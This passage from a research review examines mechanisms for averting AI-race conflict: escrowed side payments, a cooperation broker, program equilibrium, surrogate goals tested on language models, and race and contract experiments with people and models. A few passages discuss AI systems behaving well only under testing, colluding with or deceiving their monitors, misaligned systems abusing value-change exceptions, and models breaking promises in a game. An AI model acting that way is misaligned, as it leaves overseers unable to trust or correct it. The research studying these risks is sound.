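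*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested bonuses of this kind with 280 students at Purdue University. Groups of ten could contribute to projects that each needed 300 experimental dollars within two minutes. If a project succeeded, every member of the group received a private benefit between 20 and 100, whether or not they had contributed. The group's total benefit averaged 600, so the projects were well worth funding. Everyone could see contributions as they came in, and nobody could withdraw one. If a project missed its target, contributors got their money back, plus a bonus under some of the rules.

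| Rule if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Refund only** | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 |
| **Refund plus a 20% bonus** | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 |
| **Refund plus a 20% bonus for contributions in the first minute** | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 |

Both bonus rules worked better than refunds alone, and the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance. Without a bonus, a project that started slowly usually failed by a wide margin, apparently because students took the slow start as a sign that others wouldn't cooperate. When a bonus was available for the full two minutes, many students waited until the last few seconds, and some projects then narrowly missed the target. The early bonus avoided much of this and cost less.

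The experiment is good evidence that a modest bonus can help people coordinate. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the mechanism works in laboratory tests, though he invented it and helped test it. But the students' problem was easier than the one AI companies face. A group could reach 300 even if several members gave nothing, and the computer collected every contribution automatically. The students earned about $26 each, and none had to give up a chance to dominate the others.

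A contract that needs every competitor's signature gives each of them a veto. A company that hopes to win could refuse to sign or demand better terms first. If the contract took effect with fewer signatures, a company that stayed out could benefit from the others' restraint and keep the whole prize if it won. Bonuses would not stop a company from signing, winning and then not paying.

### Paying a rival not to attack

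The parties could also pay each other directly. In the earlier example of a rapid shift in power, A expects 290 from attacking now but at most 190 from peace, because B can't credibly promise to share later. B expects 190 from war and 310 from peace. A needs at least 100 more to prefer peace, and B gains 120 from it, so any payment from B to A between 100 and 120 leaves both better off than war. If B pays 110, A ends up with 300 and B with 200.

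A could take the 110 and attack anyway, which would give it 290 + 110 = 400. The money must therefore be conditional on A not attacking, and someone who can withhold it must hold it until A's opportunity to attack has passed. A then gets 290 if it attacks and 190 + 110 = 300 if it waits.

This custodian, or escrow agent, has to be out of reach of both sides. If A had even a 10% chance of seizing the fund during a war, attacking would be worth 290 + 11 = 301, slightly more than peace. B will soon be the stronger side and may try to take its money back. If A thinks B has a 10% chance of succeeding, peace is worth only 190 + 99 = 289 to A, slightly less than war. A 10% risk from either side can make an otherwise sufficient payment fail because the two sides would save only 20 by avoiding war. A more destructive war would leave more room for error.

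B also needs the money now. In the example, only 100 is available today, and A already takes all of it. B could borrow against the 400 that comes later, but a lender would agree only if it could enforce repayment against a much stronger B. An outside state or foundation that wanted to prevent the war could provide the money instead, which may be the most direct way for philanthropy to change the payoffs.

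The custodian must also be able to tell whether A has kept the agreement. An invasion would be obvious, but A might sabotage a training run and make it look like an accident. Requiring proof before withholding the money would let A attack secretly and still collect, while withholding it on suspicion alone would let B fake an attack to avoid paying.

Paying a side not to attack rewards it for being able to attack. If A could raise its chance of winning a war today from 60% to 70%, war would be worth 340 to A, and the smallest payment that kept the peace would rise from 100 to 150. A would gain from buying the weapons needed to do this if they cost less than 50, even if it never meant to use them. Other states might do the same once they saw A get paid. An agreement would have to set the payment before the parties could arm themselves to raise it, or combine the payment with limits on weapons.

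Torges suggests that established forums for negotiation could make side payments easier because they let parties bargain over several issues at once. A state that couldn't be seen to pay a rival in cash might offer better trade terms or access to chips. An advantage of offering access is that the provider can withdraw it after an attack, but a stronger provider could also withdraw it once the danger had passed.

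Tan proposes a different kind of escrow, funded by the side that wants to deploy. That side would have to deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before deployment and would get it back if the deployment proved safe. It would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. Tan ties the penalty to the missing certificate because nobody would be left to pay or collect after an existential disaster. The deposit penalises a reckless leader but doesn't compensate a rival that is losing ground, so it would not remove A's reason to attack.

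### A broker that taxes cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a way to raise money for safety without a government that can force companies to pay. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm their activity does to others. In the proposal, an independent broker arranges deals between AI laboratories that benefit from sharing computing power, data or research results. The broker charges a fee for each deal and spends the money on alignment research.

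Suppose two laboratories would gain 20 in total by pooling some of their data, but finding a suitable deal and checking that both sides kept to it would cost them 25, so they wouldn't make the deal themselves. A broker that specialised in such deals could charge 8 in total and leave each laboratory with a gain of 6. In theory, the laboratories wouldn't bypass the broker later, because it could exclude them from future deals.

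These deals help laboratories advance faster, which leaves less time for safety research. Kapelko therefore sets the broker's fee equal to the extra harm expected from this acceleration, because a lower fee would subsidise the race.

A correct fee may be more than any laboratory would pay. If a deal worth 20 to the laboratories raises the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and the disaster would cost the world 10,000, the fee should be 100. The laboratories would refuse, which would be the right outcome, but the broker would then raise no money for alignment. Kapelko assumes that large companies would gain far more from a typical deal than any reasonable fee, which is hard to reconcile with a fee that covers the risk of a global catastrophe.

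Kapelko proves that if the fees pay only for research that improves safety, the range of conditions in which rivals deploy at an expected loss disappears after a finite time. A laboratory could still deploy before then, so the outcome depends on whether safety research reaches the required level before the leading laboratory is ready to deploy.

The result can reverse if the research also speeds up capabilities. Work that helps people understand a model can also help them make it more powerful. More money then brings both dates forward, but not equally. Safety knowledge accumulates gradually, so in the stricter version of the model the broker has to quadruple its spending to halve the time that safety research needs. The spillover adds directly to the speed of capability progress, so at high spending it shortens the laboratory's time almost in proportion. The following figures are an illustration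 based on Kapelko's formulas:

| Annual spending | Years until AI can be deployed safely | Years until the leading laboratory is ready to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 12 | 9.1 |
| **4** | 6 | 7.1 |
| **16** | 3 | 3.8 |
| **64** | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Safety comes first at moderate levels of spending, but too late at low or very high levels. If the research helped capabilities twice as much, safety would come too late at every level of spending. In the simpler version of the model, no amount of money is enough once spillover exceeds a critical share. The comparison also leaves out the acceleration from the deals themselves, which would make it harder for safety to come first.

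Kapelko suggests that the broker fund only projects whose results have little correlation with general capabilities, and publish its measurements and decisions. But there is no agreed way to judge this correlation for research into how models work internally. Kapelko argues that, at worst, the broker would spend its money about as well as existing funders do. Unlike them, however, the broker would raise its money by helping laboratories advance faster, so it could leave the world worse off even if it spent the money equally well.

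The paper is a preprint that does not estimate its main quantities. It also says that American and Chinese government programmes are unlikely to share resources through a broker. The proposal is therefore better suited to companies in allied countries than to the rivals most likely to go to war.

### One system with several owners

Rivals could own one project together instead of moving money between separate projects. As an alternative, Torges considers keeping the systems separate but compatible, for example by agreeing on a standard of fairness or by giving the people who train them the same instructions for bargaining situations.

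If every relevant developer takes part in a joint system, it has no counterpart to bargain with. A joint system also ends the race between its owners, and Torges thinks their agreement would be much harder to break than an agreement to give separate systems compatible features. Even with compatible features, separate systems could still fight over something their developers hadn't foreseen.

Compatible systems are probably easier to arrange than a joint project. Torges considers the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing the agreement. The developers already know each other, so finding partners is easy in either case. An agreement on compatible features largely enforces itself, because a developer that breaks it makes its own system more likely to clash with the others. A joint project needs managers, rules and a way for formerly separate teams to work together. These costs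 rise faster as more developers join.

Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem. Countries have shared projects such as CERN, the International Space Station and the Concorde airliner, but mostly to spread the cost or get access to expertise. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States combined their work on the atomic bomb. Britain couldn't afford a programme of its own, and the Americans expected British help to be useful. Countries often join such projects to beat a competitor outside the agreement, so these projects are weak evidence that the main competitors would join forces.

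If a joint project were completely safe, the leader in a race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 would do better by joining for any share above about 6%, and its rival would do better even with no share. Many different splits would therefore benefit both sides, which leaves them a lot to argue about. The leader might demand 80% because it is ahead, while its rival insists on half because the project needs both of them. If neither gives way, they return to a race with a 75% chance of disaster. They would also have to decide what the system should do when its owners want different things, which dividing the profits doesn't settle.

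The partners learn from each other, and neither can take back what the other has learned. If the project broke up after the leader's advantage had fallen from 0.2 to 0.05, the leader's safety in a renewed race would be about 0.06 instead of 0.25. A leader that isn't sure the partnership will last therefore has a reason to withhold its best work. Withholding it makes the partnership less useful and gives the rival a reason to distrust the leader.

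Antitrust authorities can block mergers and punish agreements that reduce competition. Torges lists as an open question how far antitrust law limits coordination between developers. An agreement to slow a race is hard to reconcile with this law because it deliberately removes some of the pressure to compete. A promise to donate profits to charity may raise fewer legal problems than a promise to pay a rival, but sharing the prize equally would weaken competition by design. Governments could grant an exemption for safety, but they would then need to check that companies didn't use it to raise prices. A treaty between states would avoid some of these legal problems, though Torges expects competing national projects to be far more reluctant to join forces than companies would be.

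A joint AI system would give its owners enormous power over outsiders, and it could shift the danger of conflict rather than remove it. If all the leading American companies merged their projects, they would no longer race each other, but China would face one stronger competitor and might see more reason to attack. The owners could reduce that motive by offering outsiders a share of the profits and a say in how the system is used. Outsiders would then have to trust the owners of the only such system to keep that promise.

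## What agents that can bind themselves or read each other could achieve

Schemes for sharing money fail if a party breaks its promise once it is strong enough to get away with it. Companies and states can't prove today how they will decide later. But a company that leaves decisions to an AI system could in principle let a rival read the system's code and check what it will do. Open-source game theory is the study of what players could achieve if their programs could read each other's code.

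### Programs that cooperate because they can read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then acts for its owner. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, each side gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a side that defects alone gets 0. Suppose each side submits a program that reads the other side's program, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each side gets −1. If one side submits a different program, the other side's program defects, so the side that switched gets −2 at best. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the sides play only once and no court enforces an agreement.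 Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so reading each other's programs makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Matching text is a brittle test. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one program is enough to make both defect. Programs written separately by two companies would never pass.

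*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the matching test with a search for a proof. Its programs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Nobody can exploit such a program, provided its logic proves only true statements. But when two of these programs play each other, each one's cooperation seems to depend on first proving that the other will cooperate.

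A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this. If a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate. Real programs can only search for proofs up to a maximum length, but Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

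A program could also simulate the other one to see what it does. If both do this, each simulation contains another, and they never finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) treats a program that never stops as if it had defected. In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids the problem. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, and the others copy it. A side that always defects against this program gets 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × (−2) = −1.9, which is worse than the −1 it would get if both cooperated.

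Binding programs could also prevent the war caused by a rapid shift in power. In that example, A attacked because B couldn't credibly promise to hand over 200 later. If B put the money under the control of a program that would make the payment, and A could read the program, A would have no reason to attack. But this works only if B can't replace the program after becoming stronger.

### Peaceful programs can still fail to cooperate

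*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies an interaction between two programs. The first defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and the second cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. When they meet, the first defects and the second cooperates, so the more trusting program gets the worst payoff, even though both designs seem reasonable and each is willing to cooperate with many partners.

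The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. Swapping those words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' proof searches either both succeed or both fail, and their moves must be opposite. Since the first program cannot be exploited, it must be the one that defects. Rivals that want to cooperate therefore also need compatible designs.

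But compatible designs don't have to be identical. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the kinds with higher payoffs became more common. When the programs could read each other completely, every population ended up fully cooperative, usually with a mixture of three kinds.

### How much a rival has to be able to see

A rival cannot reason about today's AI systems as it could about a short program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained neural network's strategy as millions of numbers that mean nothing to another agent. Lin and colleagues instead have language models write strategies as ordinary code. A model reads the opponent's code, writes a response and improves it using the game's results and tests of whether the code runs. The paper reports success in several coordination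 games and a simulated foraging task, which are relatively easy cases because the agents gain by working together. Owners would also have to let the readable code make the decisions, rather than the network that wrote it.

A rival must also be sure that the program it reads is the one that will act. Suppose a company in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows inspectors a cooperative program but secretly runs one that defects. If the inspectors catch the swap, both sides defect. Cheating is worthwhile if the inspectors miss more than half of swaps. If successful cheating brought lasting dominance worth 100 instead of 0, it would be worthwhile even if they missed only about 1%. Inspection that is reliable enough for a trade deal could therefore be too unreliable for a treaty on military AI.

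Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general limit. If each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices of program) are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides would defect. Testing a system without seeing inside it can easily have this problem, because a system that can tell a test from a real crisis could behave well in the test and badly in the crisis.

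Partial information about an opponent can be enough for cooperation if it reveals something about behaviour. In the same eight-program setting, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program an imperfect signal about its opponent. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. When programs needed at least 80% confidence that their opponent was one they would cooperate with, and the signals reflected behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed only 50% confidence could cooperate at 0.14, while those that needed 100% required full transparency.

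The exact thresholds depend on these eight programs, so a government can't use them to decide how much to inspect. But the sharp jump suggests that a little more inspection could sometimes make a big difference, and that a cautious rival will need to see much more than a trusting one.

### Revealing secrets only to those who won't misuse them

In the earlier example of private information, A makes B a single offer, and B is equally likely to be strong or weak. War is worth 60 to a strong B. Suppose a strong B could prove its strength by opening its computer systems to A, but this would show A how to attack them and reduce B's chance of winning from 70% to 50%. War would then be worth only 40 to B, so A could offer it 40. B would rather keep its secret and fight, which is worth 60.

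Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed conditional disclosure as a solution. B's program reveals the information only if A's program is bound to use it in an agreed way. For example, A's program could be bound to offer B 65 if B proves it is strong and 20 if B reveals nothing, and never to use the information in an attack.

| | A's low offer, no disclosure | Conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
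| **A's average payoff** | 50 | 57.5 |
| **Payoff of a strong B** | 60, by war | 65, by agreement |
| **Payoff of a weak B** | 20, by agreement | 20, by agreement |

War no longer happens, and nobody is worse off. This removes private information as a cause of war, provided B can prove the facts in question. A state can show that it has a weapon, but it may be unable to prove how much suffering it would accept in a war. The two sides must still agree on terms. If B is strong, any offer that gives it between 60 and 80 would be at least as good as war for both sides, so A will push for 60 and B for 80.

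Binding programs in general have the same weakness. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each side gets at least what it could guarantee on its own. This leaves the sides with many possible agreements and no obvious way to choose one. In Chicken, a coin toss to decide who swerves may seem fair, but neither driver will accept it if each expects the other to give way.

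### Bargaining as before, but with less damage

A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by making failed bargaining less harmful without changing how the agents bargain. It changes the agents' instructions so that no owner ends up worse off, whatever the agents would otherwise have done. One way to do this is with a surrogate goal, which the researcher Tobias Baumann described in 2017.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, and the advertisements would cost Bob $500.

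Bob gives his agent an extra goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money. The agent must respond to a threat to burn the money exactly as it would to a threat to run advertisements. Alice can then make the harmless threat to burn the money instead, which costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work.

| How often Bob's agent gives in | Alice's average, with either threat | Bob's average, threat of advertisements | Bob's average, threat to burn money |
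|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | $220 | −$340 | −$240 |
| **50%** | $100 | −$400 | −$150 |
| **30%** | $20 | −$440 | −$90 |

Bob is better off in every row and Alice is never worse off, so neither has to know how often the agent would give in. If Bob instead had his agent refuse all threats, Alice would be worse off. If he paid her to leave him alone, he would have to work out how much her threat was worth.

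With a perfect surrogate goal, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat of burning money. To give her one, Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the threat of advertisements. If it gave in 79% of the time instead of 80%, that threat would be worth $216 to Alice, compared with $220 for the threat to burn money. But if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal and threatened the advertisements, Bob's agent would be slightly more likely to refuse and suffer the damage.

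The two sides can also jointly adopt a safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want a desert where oil has just been discovered, and that leave the decision to expert commissions. If both demand the desert and send their armies, each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

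The countries agree to send no armies and to reward their commissions as if a clash of unarmed demands were a war. The commissions face the same rewards as before, so they should make demands just as often. But a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3. If each commission makes a demand a quarter of the time, they clash one time in 16, and the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

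### When nobody loses by the change

For these results, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that agents never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is plausible for a perfectly consistent agent, but people and language models often choose differently when the same choice is worded differently. The results also require each country's instructions to apply only if the other country adopts matching ones, because otherwise one country could leave its army at home and be invaded.

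The change must not make either side bargain harder. Suppose Bob realises that burning money doesn't hurt him and tells his agent to give in only 30% of the time instead of 80%. Alice's average falls from $220 to $20, so she has good reason to ignore the surrogate goal and threaten something that does hurt him. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two possible rules to prevent this. The first is that an agent's demands must not depend on whether the other side takes part in the scheme. The second is stricter: an agent must make the same demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part. The Center considers it an open question which rule is necessary. If the second is, owners may have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

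Two sides may also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni and colleagues design programs that "renegotiate" when their demands are incompatible. According to the Center, they identify conditions under which each side would choose to take part, and their scheme leaves neither side worse off than if it had accepted the other's demand in full.

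In the earlier commitment race, A demanded 69 out of 100 and B demanded 49, and the resulting war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B. The guarantee would prevent the war and give A at least 51 and B at least 31. Because their demands were so extreme, this assures each side of only 1 more than the war would. The result also assumes that each side can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments, which is harder than checking what it will do.

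Payments make these improvements possible in more games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. By default, the second driver would never concede, because swerving is always better for it. Under the agreement, each driver first writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and the combination of what they write determines what they actually do and who pays whom.

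| What the drivers choose | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **First dares, second swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **First swerves, second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, so they get 5 and 3. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, which leaves the strategic choice unchanged. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash five times out of twelve and swerve otherwise. The threat of a crash must remain, or both would have more reason to dare. But if the lottery selects a crash, both drivers would prefer to cancel it, so the agreement must bind them even when both want out. Sauerberg and Oesterheld report that in randomly generated games, their methods find improvements much more often than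 earlier methods.

All this requires strong commitments. The 2025 paper *Promises Made, Promises Kept* examines a less demanding kind, which the other side can verify after the fact. That could suit owners who won't let others inspect their systems in advance, though discovering a broken promise is little help if the damage is already irreversible.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They compared how often models gave in to each kind. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old.

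Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 on examples worked best for making it respond to threats to burn money as it would to ordinary threats, and a three-step method did almost as well. In that method, a model first checks whether someone is threatening to burn money and, if so, rewrites the threat as an ordinary one. The model then responds to the rewritten threat in a fresh conversation, which doesn't reveal that the original was harmless.

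The researchers also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat, because an agent shouldn't start trying to prevent money from burning in general. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained model. The researchers favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

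The models could only give in or refuse, and no real opponent had to decide whether to believe them. The three-step method also works by hiding from the model that the threat is harmless, which would be much harder with an agent that remembers earlier steps or negotiates over several weeks. In early tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to give in to pointless threats. This casts some doubt on the assumption that models will respond sensibly and consistently to threats.

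### The same tools make threats believable

A program that can prove it will keep a promise can also prove it will carry out a threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that transparency could therefore encourage aggressive commitments, as in the commitment race described earlier. The Center adds that a delay in verification is dangerous because two AI systems could each bind a successor to an excessive demand before either learns what the other has done.

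Being able to predict another agent can also leave both sides worse off, as Vojtěch Kovařík and colleagues showed in 2023 for games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. Suppose a joint venture would earn two companies 3 each, but one of them, the owner of a trade secret, must hide it at one of two sites. If the partner guesses the site correctly, it takes 5 from the owner, and if it guesses wrongly, it pays the owner 5. If both choose at random, each company expects 3. If the partner can cheaply simulate the owner's choice, it always guesses correctly, and the owner would end up with −2. The owner therefore stays out of the venture, and both get nothing.

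One reply is that researchers should favour abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. The Center calls for "differential progress on cooperative commitments". Safe Pareto improvements are a good candidate, because each side can keep making the demands it would have made anyway. Conditional disclosure is another, since it lets a party reveal its strength without giving a rival the means to attack. A device that takes effect only when both sides sign the same text is also safer than one that a party can use alone. In the commitment race, A could use the one-party device to demand 69, but could not use the joint device without B's consent.

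However, researchers can't fully control how others use their work. For example, better methods for proving what a program will do would help with both kinds of device. The principle is therefore more useful for choosing between projects than for making any of them safe, and it gives funders a reason to support work on joint agreements before work on general commitment tools.

The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early systems or their developers could accidentally make these improvements impossible. For example, a developer might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone, and thinks this would carry little risk. But a misaligned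 system could abuse any exception that lets it change its own values, so developers have good reason to be cautious.

Better cooperation between AI systems can also harm the people who oversee them. Duclaux and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma mainly as a model of collusion, in which one AI is supposed to report another's misconduct but both do better if they keep quiet. The transparency that would let two rival states' systems avoid conflict would also help a company's AI and its AI monitor deceive the company. Developers could reduce this trade-off by deciding separately which systems can inspect which others, so that rival systems can read each other but a system can't read its own monitor.

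## What experiments with AI agents and people show

The theories of racing, bargaining and binding programs assume that players work out what is best for them. Researchers have begun to test how language models and people play such games. The players compete for points or small payments, so the experiments are better evidence of what changes behaviour than of how often real AI systems or their owners would fight.

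### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a new technology. In every round, both companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also pays more in the round itself, whatever the rival does:

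| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company that is ahead then wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level. But a company that wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. Its chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A company that finishes behind always keeps its round payoffs.

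In a race of nine rounds, which is the expected length, companies that never changed their choice would expect these payoffs:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | One Unsafe, one Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 each | 61 each | 109 for Unsafe, 5 for Safe |
| **60%** | 59 each | 27 each | 49 for Unsafe, 5 for Safe |
| **90%** | 59 each | 7 each | 12 for Unsafe, 5 for Safe |

With a maximum risk of 10%, the companies do slightly better if both race than if both play Safe, so they have no collective action problem. At 60% or 90%, they do much better if both play Safe. Yet a single Unsafe round beats a rival who always plays Safe. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, that round carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. The rival can catch up by playing Unsafe once too, so the companies can move from playing Safe to racing one round at a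 time.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. The data from 338 people supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups played Unsafe about equally often.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. When a player had just played Safe and the two were level, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. This fits the assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's model that rivals respond to each other's speed. If the pattern holds, one careless competitor can make the other careless. But the researchers found it by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

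The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe. That result was barely significant when the analysis accounted for the player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). When the player had just played Unsafe and the rival had played Safe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

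A setback in this game also harms only the company that took the risk. In most of the race models, a disaster harms everyone, and a large part of the problem is that each company ignores the harm to others. So the experiment can't show whether people would hold back to protect a rival or the public.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 of the human players with seven language models, each playing the same race against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

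The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. These are the shares of Unsafe choices over whole races for five of them, with 20 players behind each figure:

| Model | Risk 10% | Risk 60% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

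Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk, which is close to the best that two identical players can do in this game. GPT-5-nano was cautious even when that cost it money. The Gemini models played Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but they still played it enough at 90% risk to leave both copies worse off than if both had played safe.

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but its sequences of moves were different. Pham and colleagues sorted players with similar sequences into eleven groups, all of which included people. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's players fitted none of the groups, all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. If many owners relied on the same model, their decisions could be much more alike than if the same number of people decided for themselves. That might make a race calmer or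 more dangerous, depending on the model.

Instructions had an even larger effect than the choice of model. The researchers added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. So to judge whether a rival will be careful, a company would need to know both which model the rival uses and what the rival has told the model to do.

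The version with more companies uses different payoffs. In each round, the companies share a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and each company that plays Safe loses 1. If three companies all play Safe, each gets 0.33. If one switches to Unsafe, it gets 1.71 and the other two get 0.14 each. If all three play Unsafe, each gets 1.33.

| Number of companies | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
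|---|---|---|
| **3** | 16% | 84% |
| **4** | 27% | 87% |
| **5** | 22% | 84% |

In Gan's model, more companies make a race fiercer. The 180 races here did not get steadily fiercer as companies were added, but that doesn't refute the model. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and made the prompts longer, and the researchers tested only two small AI models from one developer.

With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. With a risk-loving executive, leaders played Unsafe more often than those in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because companies get into the lead by playing Unsafe.

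It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. When the same game was presented through different stories, its share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. Larger models may well understand the game better, but a Safe choice doesn't show that a model took the danger into account, and a different description of the same race might produce a different choice.

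### Agreements that the game enforces

The players in these races couldn't make binding agreements. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language models negotiate contracts that a computer then enforced. In the game, CT-Bench, two players cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so a player whose path crosses the other player's colour needs help. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing.

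Without a contract, the players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but they can break these promises. Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of the promises that came due and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. The average across the models was 32%.

The researchers compared this baseline with three kinds of contract. In the first, the players agree which squares each will pay for, another model turns the deal into structured data, and the game makes the payments automatically. In the second, the deal stays in ordinary language, and a judge model rereads the negotiation every turn to decide whether the deal covers a move. In the third, the players agree to transfer some of the points they earn for finishing.

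Automatic payment worked best. Across all the boards, it raised the players' total score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The kind of contract mattered most on boards where neither player could reach the goal alone:

| Arrangement | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| **No contract** | 61% |
| **Contract with automatic payment** | 79% |
| **Contract in ordinary language** | 46% |

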